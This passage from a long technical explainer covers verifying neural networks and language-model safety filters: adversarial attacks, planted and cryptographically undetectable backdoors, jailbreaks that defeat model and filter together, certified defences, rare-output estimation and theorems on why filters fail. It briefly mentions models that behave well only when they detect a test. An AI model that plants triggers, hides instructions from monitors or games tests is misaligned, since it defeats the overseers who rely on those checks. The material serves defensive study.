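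Progress in AI has so far helped with only part of this. Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems well before it could supply world models, and language models can now write proofs like those in Moon and Varshney's experiment. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. NP-completeness alone is a weak objection, since software solves many practical NP-complete problems every day, but even a faster solver wouldn't let us predict how Ms Berg will react.

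One reader asked Ammann for a sketch of a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe as long as the system sends them no more than a certain number of bits, though nobody knows the right number. With ten bits, the office agent could choose which of 1,024 standard letters Ms Berg receives, and people would have to write and check the letters beforehand.

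## Adversarial robustness and hidden triggers as forbidden behaviours

Some forbidden behaviours can be specified without modelling Ms Berg or anyone else. Suppose suppliers send the company scanned invoices, and an image classifier reads the account numbers for the agent, one digit at a time. The classifier must not start reading a 1 as a 7 because somebody has slightly altered the scan. Researchers call this requirement adversarial robustness. It involves only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it is much easier to formalise than harm or deception.

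### Local robustness and the attacker's search

To the classifier, a scan is a list of numbers x, one for each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A classifier f has local robustness at x, for a distance ε, if:

∀x′ ( ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε → f(x′) = f(x) )

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 0.05, an attacker may alter every pixel in the scan, but none by more than 5% of the range from black to white. The formula requires only that the answer stay the same under these changes, so a classifier that reads every digit as a 7 satisfies it despite being wrong about most digits.

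An attack is a search for an x′ that makes the formula false. Dreossi and colleagues describe this search with three constraints:

- x′ must be an input that the attacker is allowed to submit, for example one with all pixels between 0 and 1.
- x′ must be close enough to x by the chosen measure.
- The classifier must do what the attacker wants on x′, such as giving any wrong answer, or a 7 in particular.

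In the notation S ∥ E ⊨ φ, S is the classifier, the environment E is the attacker and φ is robustness. A successful attack is therefore a counterexample of the kind a verifier looks for, but a failed attack proves little about robustness because a better one might succeed.

Attackers who have the classifier's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. Those who see only its answers can train a substitute on them and use it to develop their attack, since inputs that cause errors in one model often cause errors in another. A proof of local robustness covers both kinds of attacker because the formula applies to every input within the distance, however the attacker found it.

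### A network small enough to check by hand

An example network has two inputs and two neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = 2·h₁ − h₂

The forbidden outcome is y below 0. At the input (1, 0.2), h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 1.2 and y is 0.4, which is allowed. We need to check whether an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.08 can push y below 0.

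Interval analysis tries to answer this by computing the range of each quantity in turn. x₁ lies between 0.92 and 1.08, and x₂ between 0.12 and 0.28. So h₁ lies between 0.64 and 0.96, and h₂ between 1.04 and 1.36. The lowest possible y is then 2 × 0.64 − 1.36 = −0.08, and the highest is 2 × 0.96 − 1.04 = 0.88. This range includes negative numbers, so the analysis is inconclusive.

The bound of −0.08 is too pessimistic. It combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.92, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.08, and no input has both. An exact analysis avoids this. Both neurons stay positive for every allowed input, so the network simplifies to y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ − 3x₂. The minimum is y = 0.08, at (0.92, 0.28), so the network is safe at distance 0.08.

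Safety fails at distance 0.12, because the attacker can choose (0.88, 0.32), which gives y = −0.08. The exact limit is 0.1, but interval analysis alone can prove safety only up to about 0.067.

Exact analysis takes much more computation when neurons can switch between zero and positive, because each combination of switches gives a different linear formula and n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Most leading verifiers therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute and split the problem only where these are inconclusive, a method called branch and bound. In the example, cutting the square of allowed inputs into four equal quarters and applying interval analysis to each is enough to prove that y never falls below 0, because the lowest of the four lower bounds is 0.

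### Random inputs and chosen inputs

At distance 0.12, about 1 random input in 54 violates the rule, so a tester would soon find a violation. At distance 0.101, only about 1 in 15,000 does, and a tester who tried 3,000 random inputs would find no violation about 82% of the time.

An attacker who has the weights needs only one try. Since y = x₁ − 3x₂ in this region, the attacker can lower y by decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂ as far as the rule allows. Dreossi and colleagues describe a well-known attack that applies the same method to large networks. It calculates which direction to move each pixel to increase the error, then moves every pixel by the full ε.

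The gap between random and chosen changes grows with the number of inputs. For example, suppose a score adds up the 784 pixels of a small picture, each with a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the right direction changes the score by 784ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical change is only √784 × ε = 28ε. If half of the attacker's maximum is enough to change the answer, random directions succeed with probability below 1 in 10⁴², so no feasible amount of random testing would reveal an attack that works every time.

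A failure rate on random inputs is still the right measure when the noise really is random, as with dust on the scanner.

### What verifiers can prove

The best-known early test of neural network verification was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. In 2017, Guy Katz and others published ten properties for its 45 networks. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the two aircraft. Under one property, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. The first checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

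These properties are now easy to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 pairs of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per pair. The tools proved that the property held for 139 pairs and found counterexamples for the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

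The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, or 94%. This figure depends on which problems people submit. On a new set of 60 problems chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty, the same tool solved 38, or 63%. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of two small vision transformers, which share their basic design with large language models but have at most 76,000 parameters rather than billions.

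Researchers also train networks specifically to make proofs about them feasible. Ladner and colleagues give results for such networks on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a distance of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to 8.

| Photographs and distance | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
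|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

For the network in the second row, the true share of robust photographs must lie between 35.5% and 36.8%. A faster verifier could therefore raise the proven share by at most 1.3 percentage points, and any larger gain would require a better network. Networks trained for robustness at the larger distance also make many more errors on unaltered photographs. Benchmarks such as RobustBench instead count the images on which a fixed set of attacks fails. Better attacks can only lower that count, so it is an upper bound on robustness, whereas a count of proofs is a lower bound.

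Verifiers also have bugs. One tool gave 94 answers in the main track that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, and even the winner gave one such answer. The organisers therefore include problems with known answers, such as logic puzzles encoded as networks, and hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the two-neuron network, the lowest y at distance 0.1 is exactly 0, so a rounding error could determine whether the network breaks the rule.

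### Global robustness

A proof of local robustness covers the neighbourhood of one input, but a deployed system will receive inputs that are not in the test set, such as next week's invoices. Global robustness is meant to cover every input. It is a hyperproperty because it has no fixed reference input, so a violation consists of two similar inputs with different answers.

Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that the obvious definition of robustness, which requires any two inputs within distance δ to get the same answer, forces the network to give one answer to everything. A picture of a 1 can be turned into a picture of a 7 through a series of changes, each smaller than δ, so if none of these changes may alter the answer, both pictures must get the same one.

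Boetius and Leue describe several ways around this. The classifier can be given an extra answer, "not robust here", for inputs near a boundary between classes. Alternatively, the rule can limit how fast the scores change instead of constraining the answers. For example, it can require the network to be Lipschitz continuous with constant K, which means that the scores for any two inputs never differ by more than K times the distance between those inputs.

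The two-neuron network satisfies this with K = 4, so an input with a score of y is safe up to a distance of y/4. For (1, 0.2), this gives 0.4/4 = 0.1, which is the exact limit. One global proof therefore gives a safe distance for every input with a positive score. In large networks, the smallest K anyone can prove tends to be high, so the safe distances are often too small to be useful.

To check such a rule, Boetius and Leue join copies of the network into one larger network, which an ordinary verifier can analyse. The standard file format for verification problems could not express properties that apply the same network more than once until its second version, released in 2026.

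### Does a small distance mean "looks the same"?

Each input in the ACAS Xu properties is a physical quantity, so an engineer can translate "straight ahead and approaching" into ranges of angles and speeds without an example input. Nobody can write down the ranges of pixel values that make a picture of the digit 1, so specifications for images usually take a picture that people have labelled and assume that every image within a small distance of it looks the same.

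*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) shows how little neighbourhoods of training pictures cover in MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. One test picture of a 1 is at distance 0.5294 from the nearest training picture, but the network classifies an altered picture only 0.2 from that training picture as an 8. The largest distance in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05. Neighbourhoods of the training pictures covered none of the test pictures.

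A better verifier could not close this gap. Setting every pixel to 0.5 turns any picture plain grey and changes no pixel by more than 0.5. A classifier that was robust at distance 0.5294 around both a 1 and a 7 would therefore have to classify plain grey as both digits.

A small distance limit also leaves out many pictures that look the same to people. A person would hardly notice if a black-and-white drawing moved sideways by one pixel, but some pixels would change from black to white, so the distance would be 1, the largest possible.

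In 2018, Justin Gilmer and others raised the more practical objection that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes small. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A fraudster can design an invoice from scratch in whatever typeface the classifier reads least accurately, so there is no original to compare it with. Local robustness is still a sensible minimum requirement, because the account number a system reads should not depend on changes that nobody can see, but it excludes only a small part of what an attacker might do.

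Geng and colleagues propose using the network's internal activity instead of distance. They record which neurons are on, and which are off, for at least 99% of the training images of the digit 1. A verifier then proves that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1. A looser pattern covers 99% but also includes inputs that the network misclassifies.

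This greatly improves coverage, but the pattern comes from the network under test. It describes what the network classifies as a 1, so it may include pictures no person would recognise as a digit.

Another approach is to build the region from examples of harmless changes. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns small networks that classify sentences. The proposers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted each one into a list of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing all the lists. The network must give the same answer throughout the box. The box approximates "means the same" better than a fixed distance does, but a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it.

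### Specifying the whole system

Seshia and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying the car's distance from other objects and leaving "pedestrian" undefined. This also shows which of the detector's errors matter. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose its camera takes ten pictures a second and first captures a stationary pedestrian at 60 metres. Ignoring delays, the car can stop in time if the detector recognises the pedestrian in any one of the first 18 pictures.

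If the detector misses the pedestrian in 5% of pictures and its errors are independent, the probability of 18 misses in a row is below 1 in 10²³. But if the pedestrian wears a coat whose pattern fools the detector, it is likely to miss them in all 18 pictures. The requirement on the whole car replaces "recognise every pedestrian in every picture" with a weaker requirement on the detector, but someone still has to show that the detector meets it under attack.

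The company's payment system is better protected. If the classifier misreads an account number, the result is almost certainly not an approved account, so the rule against paying unapproved accounts blocks the payment. International account numbers also contain check digits that reveal any single misread digit. The rule therefore holds even if the classifier has no robustness. It does not catch a misread amount, because €100 and €700 can both go to the same approved supplier. To catch that error, the company has to compare the amount with its own record of the order.

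### Backdoors as a precise property

An attacker who can influence training can also plant a backdoor, which makes a network behave normally until its input contains a trigger and then give an answer that the attacker chose. For example, the attacker might stamp a small white square on a fifth of the training pictures and label them all as 7. The trained network then reads most pictures with the square as a 7.

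Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, give this malicious behaviour a precise form. For a chosen answer t, a stamp size and a success rate θ, the network has no backdoor if:

¬∃s ∃p ( P( f(x with stamp s at position p) = t ) ≥ θ )

Under the rule, no stamp s of that size, at any position p, may make the network answer t on a fraction θ or more of ordinary pictures x. The attacker may give the stamp any pixel values but must use the same stamp for every picture. As with the leak bound, no single run can violate the rule, because the rule allows a stamp to fool the network on a fraction of pictures below θ.

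Pham and Sun first check small sets of pictures. For each possible position of the stamp, their program works out what values the stamp's pixels would need to fool the network on each picture. If these conditions contradict one another at every position, no stamp fools the network on the whole set.

The program then uses statistics to extend the result to other pictures. If a stamp worked on 90% of pictures, it would have a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of working on all five pictures in a random set. At most 41% of such sets could then be clean, meaning that no stamp works on all five pictures. The program therefore draws random sets until it has strong evidence that more than 41% are clean, and so that no such stamp exists. For one network and one target digit, this took 95 sets.

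Pham and Sun applied the first step to 51 digit classifiers, with stamps of 3 by 3 pixels and ten possible target digits. For 455 of the 510 pairs of network and target digit, they proved that no stamp worked on all of the selected pictures, of which there were at most 100. This does not rule out a stamp that fools the network on 99 of 100 pictures. They ran the full statistical test on only six networks. In the best setting, it cleared three of them for every target digit and a fourth for nine of the ten, but other cases timed out after as long as ten hours.

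On one of the six, the program found two stamps that worked on at least 80% of pictures, although nobody had planted a backdoor. The rule correctly counts these as violations, because an attacker who discovers such a stamp can use it just as well as a planted one.

The method covers only triggers that put the same pattern in the same place on every image. If the trigger can vary between images, proving its absence is at least as hard as proving local robustness.

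### What undetectable backdoors rule out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor and sells applicants a service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the bank approves the loan. The bank tests the classifier on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong, because an application almost never contains the trigger by chance.

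One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a hidden test for whether certain details of the application form a valid signature. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the firm wants. Without the key, no one can feasibly find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some triggered applications doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

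A bank that inspects the classifier's weights might notice the signature test. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give two further constructions, for simple kinds of network, in which the firm uses the agreed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

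Undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, and a firm can plant a backdoor in them that no efficient test can detect. The backdoored classifier can be fooled on every input, so a certifier that never accepts a non-robust classifier must reject it. If the certifier is efficient, it must also reject nearly all the honestly trained classifiers, because otherwise its verdicts would be an efficient test for the backdoor.

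The proofs in the verification competition are consistent with this argument. A proof of local robustness at x excludes every trigger within distance ε of x, whether or not anyone planted it. The theorem implies that such proofs will be infeasible for some training methods, even when no one has planted a trigger, but it does not show this for every method in common use.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn that the key in one of the 2022 constructions gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. The paper's new construction works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, with some conditions on the inputs and the later layers. The trainer knows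 a secret change that can be added to any input to make it very different while barely affecting the output. An attacker could use this to make the network classify a dangerous input as harmless.

The more the first layer compresses, the closer honest and backdoored networks are to statistically identical, so even unlimited computing power is of little help in telling them apart. They can be this similar because honest networks of this kind also have such secret changes, which nobody can find efficiently. The difference is what the trainer knows, and no property of the network's traces can express that. A designer can forbid triggers from existing, as Pham and Sun do, but a rule against planting them has to apply to the people who train the network.

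Some backdoors may still be detectable despite these results. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the training method can learn the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same method. In experiments on four language models, a simple secret rule became easier to plant and to reconstruct at the same time, while a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem could be neither planted nor reconstructed. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be harder than learning the rule from them.

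Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that do not depend on detection. The bank can supply the random numbers and require a proof that the firm trained the network correctly. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training, and the approach does not easily extend to firms that also choose the training method. Alternatively, the bank can add random noise to each input to drown out the trigger. This works only if the bank knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and a firm that expects the noise can plant a trigger that withstands it. Further training by the bank may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can be made to survive it.

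## Forbidden outputs of a language model under any prompt

The robustness rules for the digit classifier cover only inputs that lie close to a real scan or carry a small stamp. For the language model that writes the office agent's emails, the company wants a rule without such a limit. Whatever text the model receives from clerks, customers or web pages, it must never write a forbidden reply. With M for the model, x for the prompt (all the text it receives) and B for the set of forbidden outputs, the property is:

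∀x ( M(x) ∉ B )

For the office agent, B could be the set of replies that disclose one customer's data to another.

Most language models choose each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. They normally give every token some probability, so any forbidden text has at least a tiny chance of appearing after any prompt, and the model on its own violates a property that rules out such text. A designer can make the model always choose the most probable token, add a filter that withholds forbidden replies, or require only that the probability of forbidden replies stay below a set limit.

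### No distance and no exact test

Local robustness limits the attacker to a distance ε from a given picture, but the distance between two texts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. "Send the record to Ms Berg" and "Send the record to Mr Berg" differ by one letter, yet if the record is Ms Berg's, only the second request causes a leak. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the opposite example in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, where a few added words telling the model to refuse and explain the danger can make a harmful request harmless.

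An attacker has no reason to stay close to a particular prompt. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that prompts which look like gibberish to people can still work as attacks.

An exact test of failure is also missing. For local robustness, a program only has to compare two labels. If B has an exact test too, the missing distance doesn't matter. Suppose the forbidden replies are those that contain a sixteen-digit number. A few lines of code can check each reply and withhold any that contain one, so the property holds for every prompt without a proof about the model.

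Customer data has no such test, so the company needs a learned judge J. A filter that withholds whatever J flags keeps out all of B only if J flags all of B:

∀y ( y ∈ B → J(y) = 1 )

This is again a property over all texts, but of the judge J instead of the model M. Judging a text may well be easier than writing one, and J only has to be right about the forbidden texts that M can produce. But no verifier can check the formula, because it still refers to B, which has no exact test.

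### When model and judge fail on the same inputs

Suppose the model writes a forbidden reply to 1 prompt in 1,000, and the judge misses 5% of forbidden replies. If the judge's errors are independent of the model's, 1 prompt in 20,000 produces a forbidden reply that the judge misses. If the judge misses every forbidden reply that this model produces, the rate stays at 1 in 1,000. That can happen even if the 5% was measured correctly, because testers often measure it on examples from other sources. A model and a judge that learned from similar text may well fail on the same strange wording.

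Attackers can look for such overlaps. Chen and colleagues tested the model Llama-3-8B behind a filter that rejects prompts with improbable wording, using 50 harmful requests and an attacker with full access to the system. An attack aimed only at the model succeeded 8.0% of the time. An attack aimed at the model and filter together succeeded 88.0% of the time with the same number of steps, and 99.3% with up to five times as many. They also tried four defences on three models, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the attack succeeded on all 50 requests. Any reply not phrased as a refusal counted as a success, so some replies may have been useless to the attacker. Real attackers also tend to know less about the system.

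Shared failures also distort measurements. If the company tests its agent with the same judge that filters the replies, it will find no forbidden replies, because the filter has withheld every reply that the judge can recognise as forbidden. The company needs an independent check of a sample, preferably by people or a different kind of judge.

### Certificates for small changes to a prompt

One way to get a guarantee is to assume a limit on how the attacker can change the prompt. Kumar and colleagues take this approach with a procedure called erase-and-check. Its simplest form covers attacks that add tokens to the end of a harmful request. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a fixed limit of d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

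If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the procedure rejects the attack, whatever the added tokens are. The guarantee therefore equals the share of plain harmful requests that the filter recognises, so calculating it doesn't require running any attacks. That share was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. With d = 20, the procedure with Llama 2 let through 97% of harmless prompts.

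Erasing tokens can also make a harmless prompt look harmful. If a clerk writes "Send all customer records to the press is what the phishing mail told us to do", one of the shortened versions is "Send all customer records to the press". The number of checks needed depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker can add them only at the end of the prompt, 21 checks are enough when d is 20. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose which 20 to remove. The certificate gives no protection if the filter fails to detect a harmful request even without added tokens, so rewording the request may be enough to get past the filter.

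Many later certificates use randomised smoothing, which runs a detector on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and averages the answers. Suppose the defence hides each token with probability β, and the detector flags a share p of the altered copies of some harmful request. If an attacker changes d tokens of the request, the defence hides all of the changed tokens with probability βᵈ, and such copies look just like copies of the original. At worst, the detector flags none of the others. The share it flags is therefore at least:

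p − (1 − βᵈ)

If p is 1 and the defence rejects prompts when the share is above one half, hiding 90% of the tokens protects against six changes, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Hiding 60% protects against only one change. But when 90% are hidden, the detector has to recognise a harmful request from about one token in ten.

Chen and colleagues got somewhat better guarantees by replacing tokens at random instead of hiding them. They certified a detector based on GPT-4o against 2.02 changed tokens on average. For changes confined to the end of a prompt, the average for a Llama-3-8B detector was 6.41. Their attacks on randomised defences failed more than 60% of the time even with 20 added tokens, a much worse result than for their attacks on the fixed ones. They think the randomness hinders the search for attacks without eliminating the attacks themselves. They do not take the failures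 as evidence of robustness, since 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means.

Some certificates also rest on doubtful assumptions. SmoothLLM, an early smoothing defence, assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that success rates fall gradually instead. Its guarantee allows for a small probability that the attack survives, which makes it weaker but easier to believe.

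Smoothing can also make a model less useful, because it has to answer from damaged prompts. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, train the model to answer damaged prompts and keep the fixed parts of the prompt intact. On Llama-3, this cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. Usefulness on harmless prompts was 94.1%, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter single characters. The certificate still covers only a bounded number of changed tokens.

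Long conversations weaken such guarantees. If each round is safe with a certified probability of 95%, the bound for ten rounds is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and for fifty rounds it is 8%. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) improve on this bound by sorting conversation states into clusters and bounding the risk of staying in a cluster separately from the risk of moving to another. For GPT-4o, they report a certified probability of 55% over five rounds and 32% over ten. In tests with a gradually escalating attack, 78% of conversations stayed safe over five rounds and 62% over ten.

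The certificate doesn't cover that attack, because it assumes that the attacker changes at most five characters per message in each round. It also defines "safe" by a list of refusal phrases and suspicious keywords. Liu and colleagues estimated the terms of the bound from samples and found the clusters in harmless conversations, so an attacker may be able to steer a conversation outside all of them.

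### Estimating the probability of very rare outputs

Instead of trying to prove "never", a designer can ask how improbable a forbidden output is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the problem for a given distribution D of prompts and a program C that returns 1 for forbidden outputs. The task is to estimate:

P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), where x comes from D

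C can contain a language model. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, when asked whether the code has bugs, ends its answer with "yes". The estimate is then the probability that GPT-4 reports bugs, which can differ from the probability that the code has them.

Random testing reveals almost nothing about probabilities far below one over the number of tests. Importance sampling tests suspicious prompts more often than they would normally occur and gives each result a lower weight to compensate. Suppose one email in a million contains a certain phrase. A tester runs 1,000 emails, half of them with the phrase, so each of those 500 gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths. If 150 of the 500 lead to a forbidden reply and no emails without the phrase do, the estimate is 150 × 0.000002/1,000, or 3 in 10 million. A tester sampling emails at random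 would need several million to see one such reply.

But the tester has to find the phrase first, and if the search finds nothing, the estimate is zero. Activation extrapolation avoids the search. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and uses the spread of these records to estimate how often the activity would reach a region that produces the forbidden output. Wu and Hilton's best version splits each record into two parts and combines parts from different prompts, so 65,536 records yield over four billion artificial ones.

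The case for extrapolation is clearest for a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Finding a prompt that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers.

In practice, importance sampling did better than the other approach, and both beat random testing. Wu and Hilton tested them on three models with one, two and four layers. The target outputs had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured using over four billion random samples for each distribution. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

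Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain that extrapolation tends to overestimate probabilities because it treats the two parts of each record as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If the internal activity passes through nine levels on the way to the forbidden output, and each level is reached in a tenth of the cases that reached the one before, the probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

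When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could score better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer to err in that direction. Parulekar and Liu also introduced a score that can handle estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use.

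Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a forbidden output. With importance sampling, this means finding bad prompts and training on them, which developers already do. Extrapolation might let them train against failures for which nobody has found a prompt. Wu and Hilton also propose using a very broad distribution of prompts to catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

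This work is still far from establishing the any-prompt property. The models are tiny, and the forbidden outputs are single tokens, which a filter could block. The vocabulary in these experiments also allows nearly 5 × 10⁹³ prompts of 20 tokens, so under a uniform distribution a single bad prompt would have a probability far below any the methods have measured. Even a perfect estimate of that probability may do little against an attacker who holds the key to a backdoor.

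### SpecGuard and current classifiers

SpecGuard, the rule set for multi-turn jailbreaks by Li and colleagues, replaces one judgement of badness with 15 narrower predicates. Its program searches Chinese and English text for 52 kinds of evidence, such as numbered steps, quantities and refusals, and combines them to decide which predicates hold. One of the rules forbids this pattern:

◇ ( harmful aim ∧ X ( request to continue ∧ detailed help ) )

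In one forbidden pattern, the user states a harmful aim in one round and asks the model to continue in the next, and the model gives detailed help without refusing. SpecGuard checks each reply against the rules before releasing it, so it can withhold a reply that would complete a forbidden pattern. Checking takes about 14 milliseconds per round on an ordinary processor.

Li and colleagues compared it with four open classifiers on 10,075 conversations from three collections. The table gives the share of bad conversations each detector caught, then the share of harmless ones it flagged.

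| Detector | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 98.4% / 2.8% | 96.9% / 10.7% | 90.7% / 3.6% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 62.7% / 3.0% | 47.5% / 1.8% | 58.3% / 6.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 29.2% / 1.2% | 48.8% / 0.9% | 53.9% / 2.2% |
| BingoGuard-8B | 22.4% / 1.2% | 15.9% / 1.8% | 5.6% / 7.6% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 8.7% / 0.7% | 9.5% / 0.2% | 13.5% / 1.7% |

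The classifiers judged each round separately, which puts them at a disadvantage when an attack develops over several rounds. On the English conversations, SpecGuard's six rules about consecutive rounds caught 172 bad conversations that its other rules had missed, but also raised 14 more false alarms. Most of its lead, though, comes from its four rules about single rounds, which can draw on some earlier context. On their own, these scored 0.90 on F1, a combined measure of hits and false alarms where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the best classifier. The comparison includes only open models of modest size, so it does not show how well the large AI companies' own filters work.

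SafeMTData labels every complete attack as bad, even if the model finally refused, so an alarm can count as correct there although the model gave no forbidden answer. Bad conversations also made up more than half of each collection. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 were bad, fewer than 1% of SpecGuard's alarms would be for bad conversations at the English error rates.

Li and colleagues prove that the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the predicates match a forbidden pattern. The proof applies only after the program has turned the text into predicates, so it doesn't cover wording that the program fails to recognise. The attacks in the three collections weren't designed to defeat SpecGuard, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help people evade them. Given the experiments by Chen and colleagues, detection rates are likely to be much lower against an attacker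 who studies the system first.

### What the impossibility results on filtering rule out

Better detection rates would not show whether a filter could ever come with a guarantee. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter that judges text by its meaning can have one. They define a filter as a function that leaves permitted text unchanged and replaces all other text with something permitted, such as a refusal. Rice's theorem applies if the rule concerns what a program in the text would do. Another theorem in the paper also covers ordinary text of limited length.

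The theorem assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way the user requests, and that the filter receives only the rewritten answer. It also assumes that a forbidden text stays forbidden in any form the user can convert back. For any harmless answer and any forbidden one, some reversible rewriting swaps the two. The filter has no information about which rewritings the user knows, so it must treat the harmless answer as a possible disguise for the forbidden one. The same argument applies to every answer, so the filter must block either everything or nothing.

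The theorem proves less than it seems to, because the same standard would forbid "Your parcel arrives on Monday" on the grounds that two people might have agreed that it stands for something terrible. The company cares whether the model actually encoded Ms Berg's record in that sentence, which depends on the prompt as well as the reply. The theorem is a good reason to define B as a set of prompt-output pairs instead of a set of outputs.

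Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply to filters that examine the prompt and answer together. Rice's theorem still applies to such filters when a prompt contains a program, and users can combine harmless answers into something harmful.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long time to solve however many computers work on them in parallel, are as hard as cryptographers believe. Given any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, they construct a model and a source of bad prompts that look innocent but each have a harmful instruction locked inside by a puzzle. The filter doesn't have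 time to solve the puzzle, so it misses an instruction that the model has time to unlock and follow.

The theorem proves only that some model defeats every fast filter. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may be contrived, but flaws in cryptography that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. One such case hardly shows that the danger is common. Still, the theorem is an obstacle for a company that buys a model it cannot inspect and wants a guarantee from a fast filter in front of it. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a weaker cryptographic assumption is enough to show that even a filter given more time than the model will fail.

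Ball and colleagues also prove that for any model, there is another of similar speed, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient output filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter is allowed to run for longer than the model. The definition of harm is unusual because neither the model nor the filter can compute it, and harm becomes apparent only from an answer's consequences. They compare this to a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The result gives little reason to doubt that a filter can recognise customer data, which a clerk can usually identify quickly.

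### More computing power, or access to the model's internals

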